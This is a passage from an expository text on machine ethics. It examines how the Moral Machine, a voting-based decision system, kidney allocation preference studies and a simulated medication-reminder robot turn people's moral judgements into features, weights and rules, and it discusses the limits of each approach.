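Suppose a visitor spares a girl who is crossing legally and lets the car hit an elderly woman who is crossing illegally. The visitor might care about age, the law or both, and one answer doesn't show which. The program randomly assigns who is crossing legally and who is in the car's path. Over millions of answers, these factors balance out between younger and older groups, so the remaining difference in how often each group is spared is the effect of age.

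Researchers call this quantity the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Let *Y* be 1 if the visitor spares a group and 0 otherwise, and let *r* stand for a combination of the other attributes. For age,

AMCE = Σ*ᵣ* P(*r*) [E(*Y* | younger, *r*) − E(*Y* | older, *r*)].

To measure the effect of age, the researchers subtracted the share of older groups that visitors spared from the share of younger groups they spared, holding everything else the same, and averaged the difference over all combinations of the other features. The result was 0.49. Every dilemma about age is a choice between a younger group and an older one, so if visitors spare the younger group in a share *p* of dilemmas, the difference is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An effect of 0.49 therefore means that they spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, which means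 visitors chose it about 53 per cent of the time.

The supplement by Awad and colleagues describes a few corrections the design needed. Passengers cannot cross a road illegally, so the team compared passengers with pedestrians only where there were no crossing signals. The method also assumes that earlier dilemmas do not affect a visitor's answer, and the team varied the order of the dilemmas between sessions.

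An average effect may not describe any particular dilemma. If age had an effect of 0.7 among people crossing legally and 0.3 among people crossing illegally, the average could be 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. The team looked at such interactions separately.

The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. Late in the project they added some between similar groups, such as two groups of men, but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expect that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, status, age, fitness and gender. The effect of age would fall to about 0.25 with no change in visitors' preferences.

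### Who answered and how countries differed

The Moral Machine site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. These preferences conflict with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not argue that governments should follow the public here, but they warn of a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

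To compare countries, the team took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by how strongly each of nine features affected respondents' choices. This produced three clusters, which the team labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people.

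People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Respondents from countries with more income inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. A car that used one worldwide set of weights would therefore match some countries' preferences poorly, even though the researchers used the same nine attributes everywhere.

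Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. But they think the sample is close to the tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars first. They also found that differences between countries matched established cultural groupings, which is some evidence that the answers were not just noise. Among the 492,921 people who completed a survey about themselves, age, gender, income, education, politics and religion affected the strength of preferences but did not reverse any of them.

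### Verdicts without a say in the features

Visitors could not add features to this analysis, so it counted any reason missing from the researchers' list as support for something on the list. Suppose a visitor thinks the car's owner should bear the risk because he skipped a brake inspection. If she spares the pedestrians, the analysis records a preference for pedestrians over passengers.

The website offered more freedom in its Design mode, where visitors could create their own scenarios, including ones in which people were injured or their fate was unknown. These scenarios might have revealed features that the researchers had missed, but Awad and colleagues analysed only the standard dilemmas. In the survey, people used sliders to indicate how much they thought each of the same nine attributes should matter.

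Visitors also could not easily say that a feature should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley format had produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally.

The format can't fully explain the effect of age. A visitor who wanted to ignore age could always have told the car to stay on course, and if everyone had done so, the effect would have been close to zero. Most visitors evidently did use age when they had to choose. But someone may use age to break a tie in an online game and still object to a manufacturer programming it into a car, so the objection to the format is serious for anyone who wants to turn the results into policy.

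### From votes to a decision procedure

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, Awad described the experiment as purely descriptive. But he also helped build a system that makes decisions from its data. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue that when ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, a machine can decide by aggregating people's opinions.

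Their system collects comparisons from voters, learns a model of each voter, combines the models into one, and uses the combined model to choose when a dilemma arises. The data came from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, who together had made about 18 million choices.

The system describes each possible outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, one gives their total, and the other two record whether they are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter *i* has a list of weights *βᵢ*, one for each number. If *x* and *z* are two outcomes, the probability that the voter prefers *x* is

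Φ(*βᵢ* · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 in the weighted scores gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. The program chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

The combined model is the average of the voters' weights. In an emergency, the car multiplies each outcome's numbers by these average weights, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with a single model of this type, that outcome would win under most common voting rules. The car therefore doesn't have to run a million models in a split second, and nobody has to decide which voting rule to use.

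However, averaging the weights can give a different result from holding a vote. If two voters give outcome A a weighted score 1 higher than outcome B's, and a third gives B a score 3 higher than A's, the chances that they prefer A are about 84, 84 and 0.1 per cent. The average is 56 per cent, so A would win a vote. But the average difference in score is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, which is negative, so the combined model picks B because the third voter's large weights outweigh those of the other two.

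Conflicts like this seem to be rare in the real data. In 3,000 tests, the combined model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how much the system loses by averaging, but they do not show that the models match the people. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test that for the whole group because they did not know what 1.3 million real voters would have chosen together.

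The individual models may be unreliable, because each has 23 weights and voters had answered only about 14 dilemmas each on average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few, and point to later work that improved predictions by learning from all the voters together. In their simulations with 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 10 features, but only 74.6 per cent with 20.

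### What the voting system can represent

The system can compare groups containing any number of people of each type, and it always gives an answer. Noothigattu and colleagues intend it only as a fallback for when the car has no technical way to avoid the crash and the law does not settle what to do.

The model adds up weighted scores, so it cannot represent some ordinary opinions. A voter might think that crossing illegally should count against an adult but not against a small child, but the model applies the same weight for crossing illegally to everyone. A new feature for children who cross illegally would fix this, but somebody would have to think of it first. The model also has trouble with thresholds, such as the one in MedEthEx's rule about fully autonomous refusals.

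Noothigattu and colleagues say that the choice of features may be contentious. In their examples, the list may include too much, since many people would object to a car that considers gender or profession, but it also leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. A manufacturer could delete gender before training the system, but voters would have no part in that decision about features.

Voting has an advantage if people make different mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views may cancel out their individual errors. This would help with visitors who were careless or badly informed, but not with a missing feature, because every voter's model lacks it.

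Some of the same researchers applied the approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees rather than anonymous visitors to a website, and many compared up to 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted individual choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Having more answers per person probably helped, and the voters' knowledge of the work may have helped too.

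### Do hypothetical answers match real choices?

All the Moral Machine's verdicts are about imaginary crashes. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether answers to imaginary dilemmas predict what people do. Participants answered trolley-style dilemmas and then faced a real decision to give an electric shock to one mouse or let five other mice receive it. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know that. The researchers also gave a second, smaller sample a hypothetical version of the mouse dilemma.

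In the 208-person experiment reported by Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018), participants' answers to the trolley dilemmas did not predict whether they would shock the single mouse, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision. People were twice as likely to refrain from the shock when the choice was hypothetical. *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys*, the conference abstract on the experiment, describes the hypothetical choices as more often deontological, meaning closer to a rule against doing harm whatever the outcome.

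A small study can easily miss a real association, but Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that theirs had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting one as strong as they had found in the hypothetical sample. In that sample, answers to the trolley dilemmas were associated with what people said they would do to the mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14. The researchers found no such association with what people actually did, though they could have missed a weaker one.

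It is harder to know how far the result extends beyond mice. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that earlier studies had already compared hypothetical and real dilemmas, and that this study changed the victims to mice and the harm to an electric shock. A person who would shock a mouse to spare five others might behave differently if the victims were human.

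The result casts doubt on whether the voting system's model of someone's clicks is also a model of what that person would do. But it does not follow that the system should copy real behaviour instead. Bostyn suggests, in Medical Xpress (2018), that people are free to pick the most socially acceptable answer when they don't have to live with the consequences, and that there is more pressure to do the right thing in real life. He also notes that participants who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards. They may have made the better choice or just the one they were pressured into, and we cannot tell which from the experiment.

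A personal stake can also change a hypothetical answer. Yu and colleagues describe research in which people were more willing to have a car sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians when the car was not their own. The Moral Machine asked its visitors to judge as outsiders, so their answers might differ from what car buyers want.

### What crash dilemmas leave out

Every standard Moral Machine dilemma specifies exactly who is in front of the car and who will die under each choice. Real cars have to deal with probabilities. Suppose that swerving would hit one person, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, and staying on course would hit three people, who each have a 20 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the car swerves and 0.6 if it does not. The Moral Machine would describe this as one person against three, just as it would if anyone hit was certain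 to die, so no rule based only on its features could treat the two cases differently.

Speed is missing from the nine attributes for a similar reason, even though a pedestrian may survive a slow collision but not a fast one. Speed also matters in ordinary driving, because a car that slows down near a school may never face the dilemma.

The attributes include the law only as a fact about pedestrians, and they do not cover what the car's owner or manufacturer owes to other people. Under the German guidelines, those who create a risk on the road must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The voting system could follow such a rule only if somebody applied it before the vote.

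Awad and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to assume certainty about identities and outcomes, but say they needed to do so to keep the project manageable. Even without uncertainty, a dozen attributes produce millions of scenarios. Simplified cases are also scientifically useful, because an experimenter who wants to know whether age affects people's verdicts has to hold speed and risk constant or vary them at random. Real crashes are a poor source of data on dilemmas, because drivers who die cannot describe their choices and survivors may not realise they had a choice.

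This defends the experiment better than it defends using the experiment's weights in a car. The effect of age is an average over the attributes the researchers included. If people cared less about age when the risk of death was small, the Moral Machine's data could not show it, because the risk was always 100 per cent. Isolating a factor can establish that it matters to people in some cases, but programming a car also requires knowing how much it matters in combination with the other factors present on the road.

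### Agent, deed and consequence in ordinary traffic

Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues at North Carolina State University want to replace the crash scenarios with everyday traffic scenarios. Shipman (2023), in *Ditching the Trolley Problem*, announced a paper by Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Dubljević that proposes presenting these scenarios in virtual reality and using a different set of features. The features come from the agent, deed and consequence model of moral judgement, according to which people consider the character or intent of the person acting, what the person does, and what results.

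In one scenario, a parent drives a child to school. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a version in which the parent is abusive, runs a red light and causes an accident. The parent's character, the decision at the light and the outcome vary across eight versions, enough for every combination of two options for each. Each participant rates the morality of the driver's behaviour in one version from 1 to 10. The researchers can then estimate the effect of each component much as Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of age.

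*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to low-stakes traffic decisions in a survey of professional philosophers. The researchers chose character, conduct and outcome in advance from a psychological theory, so a survey like this can test whether each affects people's verdicts, but not whether the three are sufficient.

These scenarios are closer to normal driving and include motives, which the Moral Machine leaves out. But they were written about human drivers, and two of the three features are difficult for a car to use. The car has no record of kindness or abuse for a rater to consider, and its cameras can't reliably tell whether another driver is a good parent. A rater may judge a driver who runs a red light more harshly if an accident follows, but the car has to choose before it knows the outcome. Its designers would have to replace the outcome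 with a probability of harm, which the crash dilemmas also lacked.

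## How kidney allocation studies let people name the features

Visitors to the Moral Machine could judge crashes only by features that its researchers had already chosen. Some kidney allocation researchers have instead begun by asking people which features should count. In the basic task, two patients need a transplant, only one kidney is available, and the respondent decides who gets it.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took this approach from an open question to a working algorithm for kidney exchanges. These exchanges help patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. Two such patients can swap donors, and larger groups can trade in a cycle. Exchanges use an algorithm to look for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney.

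Sometimes several sets are equally good by that measure. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients each have type B and a donor with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not both. A standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base that choice on features that people think should matter.

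### From a public list to a tie-breaker

Researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four attributes that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The table shows how often each category came up.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
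| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future, such as life expectancy | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three categories and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These values give eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs. A new group of 289 online workers each judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

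To turn these choices into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each profile *i* has a positive score *pᵢ*, and the probability that a respondent chooses *i* over *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

The team fitted the scores to the choices, much as Noothigattu and colleagues fitted their voters' weights. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team assigned a score of 1 to the highest-scoring patient, a 30-year-old who rarely drinks and has no other health problems. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, so the model predicts that respondents will choose the healthier patient with probability 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81 per cent. A 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer scores 0.103 and a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer scores 0.070, so the model predicts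 that respondents will choose the younger patient 60 per cent of the time.

A score four times as high means only that respondents choose that patient more predictably, not that the patient's life is four times as important. Respondents also never chose between, say, two patients and three. Freedman and colleagues therefore use the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the solution of that size with the highest total score.

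In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and prioritising algorithms each found kidneys for about 62 per cent of patients. But the prioritising algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a patient of blood type O. The results barely changed when the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1 that kept the profiles in the same order.

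Only the ranking matters much, then, so a modest majority in the survey becomes a fixed rule in the exchange. If the two type B patients in the earlier example were the young heavy drinker and the old light drinker, the algorithm would always choose the young one, although the model predicts that 40 per cent of respondents would choose the old one.

### Where the researchers' choices come back in

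The public supplied the first list of features, but the researchers decided which to keep. Their question had given age as an example, which they acknowledge probably added to its 80 mentions. They discarded attributes that the American exchange already used, such as medical compatibility. They also kept only the top three categories, because mentions dropped sharply after the third. This excluded dependents, even though mentions in favor of counting them outnumbered those against by more than three to one.

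An open question also measures what comes to mind, which may differ from what people would accept if someone suggested it. Freedman and colleagues note that only nine mentions favoured using criminal records, but 30 of the 100 respondents might have said yes if asked directly.

The researchers changed the public's categories most when they turned them into specific values. "Health that depends on behaviour" became alcohol, and "general health" became skin cancer in remission. Someone who had smoking in mind might not think that drinking should count at all. Because the survey used only two ages, it could not show whether people's preference for younger patients grows steadily or begins at some point in old age. Although the public named the categories, the researchers partly specified the features in the algorithm.

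Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these scores on real patients. They say a real exchange should consult medical experts about which characteristics to use, and involve patients, donors and hospital staff in setting the weights. But they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

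### What patients and professionals would add

Several studies have put similar questions to people with more experience of kidney disease. Tong, Jan and colleagues ran discussion groups with 37 Australians who were on dialysis or had received a transplant (*Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, 2012). Gibbons, Cinnirella and colleagues interviewed 36 British patients (*Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, 2017). *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* compares patients' preferences with those of 113 healthcare professionals.

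| Group | Source of the features | What the group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| American public (Freedman and colleagues) | Respondents' own answers, which researchers sorted and cut | Age, behaviour that affects health, general health |
| Australian patients (Tong and colleagues) | Group discussion, with additions from earlier research | Tissue match, waiting time, medical urgency, chance of surviving surgery |
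| British patients (Gibbons and colleagues) | A list of 13 factors from the researchers | Tissue match, risk of dying without a transplant, being under 18, blood group match |
| Healthcare professionals (*Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*) | Features in a choice experiment | Less weight on tissue match than patients gave it, and more on dependents |

Some of the differences come from the methods. Tissue match is missing from the public's list because Freedman and colleagues had removed compatibility. The British list had no item for lifestyle, yet in interviews patients discussed whether substance abuse should lower someone's priority. Researchers who use a closed list can therefore miss a feature even when they ask the right people.

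The disagreement about tissue matching may be partly about facts. Australian patients ranked it first, mainly because they wanted to spare recipients the trauma of losing a new kidney. Tong and colleagues suggest that patients may not know that better drugs against rejection have made close matching less important. If that explains the disagreement, patients and professionals could agree that the kidney's survival matters and differ only about how to predict it, and better information would be more useful than a vote.

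People disagree about whether a potential recipient's dependents are relevant, and more medical knowledge would not settle the disagreement. Some Australian patients wanted to give priority to parents of young children, while others thought this would discriminate unfairly against people without children. The British patients rated the importance of a potential recipient's number of children at 6.2 out of 10 on average, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10.

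Kidney specialists seem to see the choice of features as partly a question of who may decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, describe an earlier study by Tong and others in which nephrologists seemed to put patients' health first and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. A nephrologist can believe that a patient's children matter but that doctors should not be the ones to weigh them. Researchers who recorded only the features nephrologists were willing to use would wrongly conclude that nephrologists considered children irrelevant.

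One of the British patients similarly saw a patient's age and family as relevant but objected to giving anyone the power to act on them. She said it sometimes seemed unfair when a young person with a family did not get a kidney, but she did not want anyone "playing God" by deciding who was needier. She preferred the existing system because it was more neutral.

Most of the Australian patients agreed in principle that younger people should come first, but a few older ones on dialysis said they would not give up a kidney to a younger person who had waited less time. They argued that an older patient who missed one kidney was less likely to be offered another. Even if this argument is self-interested, the chance of a later offer is a reasonable candidate for an ethically relevant feature, and it is not among the public's main categories.

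Patients also disagree about how much waiting time should matter. The Australians ranked it joint second, while the British patients placed it ninth of 13 and wanted it to have less influence than it had in the British system. The studies used different lists and scales, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

We have less evidence about which features ethicists would name. Keswani and colleagues report that Krütli and others asked ethicists, health professionals and the general public to evaluate policies that balanced equality and medical benefit differently. The groups preferred significantly different policies. However, this does not show that ethicists would name different features from the other groups, because people who name the same features can still prefer different policies if they weigh those features differently.

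### Why the same feature can mean different things

Keswani and colleagues wanted to know how people use features once they have named them. In 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined being on a hospital committee writing allocation rules. The participants first said which features should and should not count. They then chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. The profiles included the years of life each patient would gain, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, waiting time and past serious crimes.

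Participants often gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some thought waiting time mattered because a patient who had waited longer probably needed a kidney more urgently. Others mentioned how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, or said it was only fair for the person who had waited longest to go first. Some participants likewise used past drinking to predict whether a patient would look after a new kidney, while others used it to hold the patient responsible for the illness.

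These reasons lead to different verdicts on a patient who drank heavily but has since completed treatment and stopped. The patient's recovery may reassure someone who is worried about the new kidney, but not someone who blames the patient for past behaviour. Freedman and colleagues' alcohol feature records only drinking before diagnosis, so it cannot distinguish this patient from one who is likely to start again. The reminder device that logs only "dose missed" has the same problem, which can arise even when the public has suggested the feature.

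### What thresholds do to a list of weights

Many systems that learn from people's choices add up weighted features, as the Moral Machine's voting system does. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight cannot capture. One cared whether a patient had any dependents, but did not distinguish between one and two. A fixed weight for each dependent would make the second add as much to the total as the first.

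As in the voting system, a designer could fix this by adding features, such as whether a patient has any dependents, or whether they have young dependents, since some participants counted only those. The designer may not be able to tell which features to add from people's choices alone, but participants explained their rules when an interviewer asked.

Other rules are harder to repair. One participant gave first priority to the number of years a patient would gain, but looked at dependents if two patients were close on that. Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less, and consider three invented patients.

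| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

The years are close between A and B and between B and C, so dependents decide both choices: B beats A, and C beats B. But A would gain ten more years than C, so A beats C. If *s* is a patient's total score, a scoring system would need *s*(B) > *s*(A), *s*(C) > *s*(B) and *s*(A) > *s*(C), which is impossible. Any method that gives each patient a single score, including the Bradley-Terry model, will fail to predict at least one of these three choices, however it weights or combines the features.

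This does not necessarily mean an allocation system should copy the participant's rule. When all three patients are waiting, the rule puts none of them ahead of both others, and a system that compared them two at a time could choose a different patient depending on which pair it compared first. The participant might well revise the rule after seeing this. A scoring system would avoid the inconsistency, but its designers would decide how to resolve it, and the participant might have resolved it differently.

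Fixed weights bear some resemblance to how people think. When Keswani and colleagues described five strategies to participants, many said that assigning priority weights was closest to their own approach, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Four participants also used a rough points system for difficult choices. Because there were only 20 participants and each made three choices, the interviews are better evidence that people's methods vary than that any one method is common. Participants' explanations may also have left out some of what influenced them.

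### When people change their minds or want to know more

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. Two changed their minds about whether dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said working hours should not count, but then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. The features these participants listed depended on when the researchers asked. A survey like the one by Freedman and colleagues records the first list people think of, before they have tried to apply it to a case.

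Participants' later answers are not necessarily better, because an interviewer's questions might lead someone to give up a sound opinion that is hard to defend aloud. Still, a person who discovers a reason for counting working hours has used a difficult case to identify a feature they had missed or dismissed, which is something GenEth depends on its ethicists to do.

Six participants were unsure of some of their judgements. Some said they needed more information about the patients, which might change their decision. A forced choice records their answers as if the profiles had contained enough information. An interviewer can ask what else they want to know, and their replies may identify a missing feature. A missing feature would also help to explain why the same person might answer differently on another day, since people may make different assumptions about it each time.

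### The same choices ten times in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people's answers change. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. The larger of the two studies analysed the answers of 52 people.

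When one patient was clearly better placed, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three harder pairs, they did so between 86 and 88 per cent of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. All but five of the 52 participants changed their answer at least once on at least one of the six pairs.

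Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and found that answers changed more often when the two patients' total scores were close.

Pairs of patients that a person can barely choose between are the most useful for estimating weights. If someone always prefers a patient who would gain 20 years of life to one who would gain five and has a dependent, researchers learn only that this person values 15 more years above one dependent. They need closer pairs to find out how many years a dependent is worth. People's answers to those pairs are the least dependable, even though that is where a fixed list of weights looks most precise.

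The team also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. With one standard method, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, on average, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person could come from the difficulty of learning from 60 answers. When Boerstler and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a simulated respondent who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models agreed only 89 per cent of the time. That difficulty could therefore account for about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement, and the other nine or so may reflect real changes. This is a rough estimate because the simulated rules may be easier or harder to learn than a person's own.

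Changes like these distort a model of one person more than they distort the pooled scores of Freedman and colleagues, where independent changes partly cancel out. But pooling does not show which of a person's two answers is the considered one. None of the participants had a stake in the decision, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that doctors and kidney patients might change their answers more or less often, or for different reasons.

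### What happens when people can flip a coin

Someone who changes their answer from day to day may be indifferent between the two patients. To test what happens when people can say so, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 kidney allocation questions to two groups. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while the other 62 people could also choose to flip a coin.

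The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether these answers could show which patient in each question would be more popular if people were forced to choose. They tried ignoring the coin flips and counting each one as half a vote for each patient, but neither method worked.

| Method | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
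| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips ignored | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips split equally | 77% |

One of their examples shows how a forced choice can create a preference. Two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A model trained on the forced choices would treat one extra drink as almost decisive between otherwise equal patients, even though most people apparently thought it should not decide who got a kidney. Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine applies to the forced choices too, because respondents had no way to say that a difference should not count.

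The obvious way to allow for this is to assume that people flip a coin when two patients are too close. In one of the models used by McElfresh and colleagues, *d* is the first patient's value to the respondent minus the second's, and λ measures the respondent's willingness to flip a coin. The probability of a coin flip is

*e*^λ / (*e*^λ + *e*^*d* + *e*^−*d*).

With λ = 1, the model predicts a coin flip 58 per cent of the time if the patients are equally placed (*d* = 0), and 27 per cent of the time if *d* = 2.

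A second, larger survey suggested that closeness is only one reason for indecision. The team compared eight models on the answers of the 106 participants who chose the coin at least once. The model above fitted 29 of them best. A model in which people are reluctant to choose when both patients have strong claims fitted another 22 best. A small neural network did best for 30, but it doesn't explain why they were undecided. Each participant's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so it would be unwise to rely on the result for any one person, but the overall pattern is still evidence that people flip the coin for different reasons.

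When features are weighted, it matters why a person would not choose between two patients. If the person sees the patients as nearly equal, a tie-breaker that picks either one does that person little wrong. If both patients have strong claims, the person may be refusing to make the choice or to take responsibility for it. Forcing an answer would record that refusal as a slight preference for one patient, and an algorithm with weights learned from such answers would act on that preference every time.

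### Learning the procedure as well as the weights

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to model how each person decides, including how the person transforms or ignores features. They suggest combining rules with weights. A model might first apply a person's rules, such as ignoring small differences in waiting time, and then use a weighted total if the rules don't settle the choice. Such a model would still be easier to inspect than a neural network, and it would fit participants who use simple rules for most choices and add up points for the rest.

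They also propose two ways to collect better evidence. Researchers could follow a long survey with a short interview, which would be cheaper than interviewing everyone at length. They could also show a respondent two patients, leave out one value, and ask what it would have to be to make the choice equal. If someone says that a patient without dependents would need to gain eight more years to match a patient with one, that answer directly gives the exchange rate between years gained and having a dependent. This rate may differ from the one implied by the person's choices, since earlier research on economic preferences found that the two methods can produce different results.

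Even if models accurately represent how each person decides, they still have to be combined into a single policy. Keswani and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to reach agreement. Members could explain why a feature matters to them and hear objections before anyone assigned weights. Patients could raise the chance of a later offer, and doctors could explain what a close tissue match now achieves. The assembly could also discuss who should be allowed to act on a feature such as dependents, a question that a survey about two patients leaves out.

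These are proposals, and Keswani and colleagues say the new models need testing on many more choices than the three in their interviews. Such a test should also show participants the rules that a model has learned for them. If someone's rules go in a circle, as in the example of patients A, B and C, that person, rather than the designer, could then decide which rule to give up.

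## Robots that learn from practitioners' verdicts

Few of the people who answered the kidney surveys had ever decided who should get a kidney. Carers and fitness instructors, by contrast, make decisions about other people every working day, and several research teams have tried to teach robots to make such decisions. In most of these projects, someone with relevant experience judged what the robot should do, while the researchers chose which facts about the situation it could use.

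The medication robot that Ramanayake and Nallur simulated shows this division. As before, a resident has acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine, and the robot must alert a care worker, remind the resident again or just record the incident.

### Rules, scores and character

The robot has two fixed rules. It must obey the resident's instructions, and it must report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. A robot that always followed the reporting rule would send an alert over every skipped painkiller. Ramanayake and Nallur therefore let the robot break a rule if a stored expert opinion supports doing so and the robot's "character" permits it.

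The robot's autonomy scores run from 1 for obeying an instruction to −1 for physically restraining the resident. For wellbeing, the robot takes the most likely value of a probability distribution. If it only records the missed dose, this works out as

*W* = (α − 1)β − 1.

Here α is 10 for a painkiller, 4.5 for a blood pressure tablet and 1.65 for insulin, and β shrinks as the number of missed doses *n*, including the present one, goes up:

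β = *e*^(−2.65 − *n*/2) + 0.01.

Recording a first missed painkiller therefore scores about −0.52 for wellbeing, a blood pressure tablet −0.82 and insulin −0.97. Alerting the care worker gets the same score, but positive. One of the ethical assumptions in these formulas is that an alert does exactly as much good as the missed dose does harm, whether the care worker can come in ten minutes or not until morning.

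The robot's character consists of three settings: how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. Suppose the expert opinion supports breaking a rule for the sake of the resident's autonomy. The action's wellbeing score must then be at least

(*C* − 10)/10,

where *C* is the robot's wellbeing setting. With a setting of 3, the minimum is −0.7, so the robot can record the missed painkiller. With a setting of 8, the minimum is −0.2 and the robot has to reject that option, even though the expert approved of it. The robot also checks that the action does enough for autonomy and that the risk is acceptable.

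### Looking up the carer's opinion

The expert opinions are the stored verdicts of one carer with over ten years' experience, each with the value behind it. In a new situation, the robot finds the three most similar stored cases and takes a weighted vote among them. A case at distance δ has a weight of 1/δ, capped at 10.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to record a first missed blood pressure tablet. Its three nearest cases are below, with invented numbers.

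| Stored case | Distance | Carer's verdict on recording | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Unacceptable, because of wellbeing | 5 |
| B | 0.4 | Acceptable, because of autonomy | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | Acceptable, because of autonomy | 2 |

Recording loses by 5 to 4.5 and would also break the reporting rule, so the robot rejects it without checking its character settings. If case A had been slightly further away, at a distance of 0.25, its vote would have fallen to 4, recording would have won, and the robot would have checked those settings. Recording scores −0.82 for wellbeing, so only a robot with a wellbeing setting of 1.8 or lower could have gone ahead with it.

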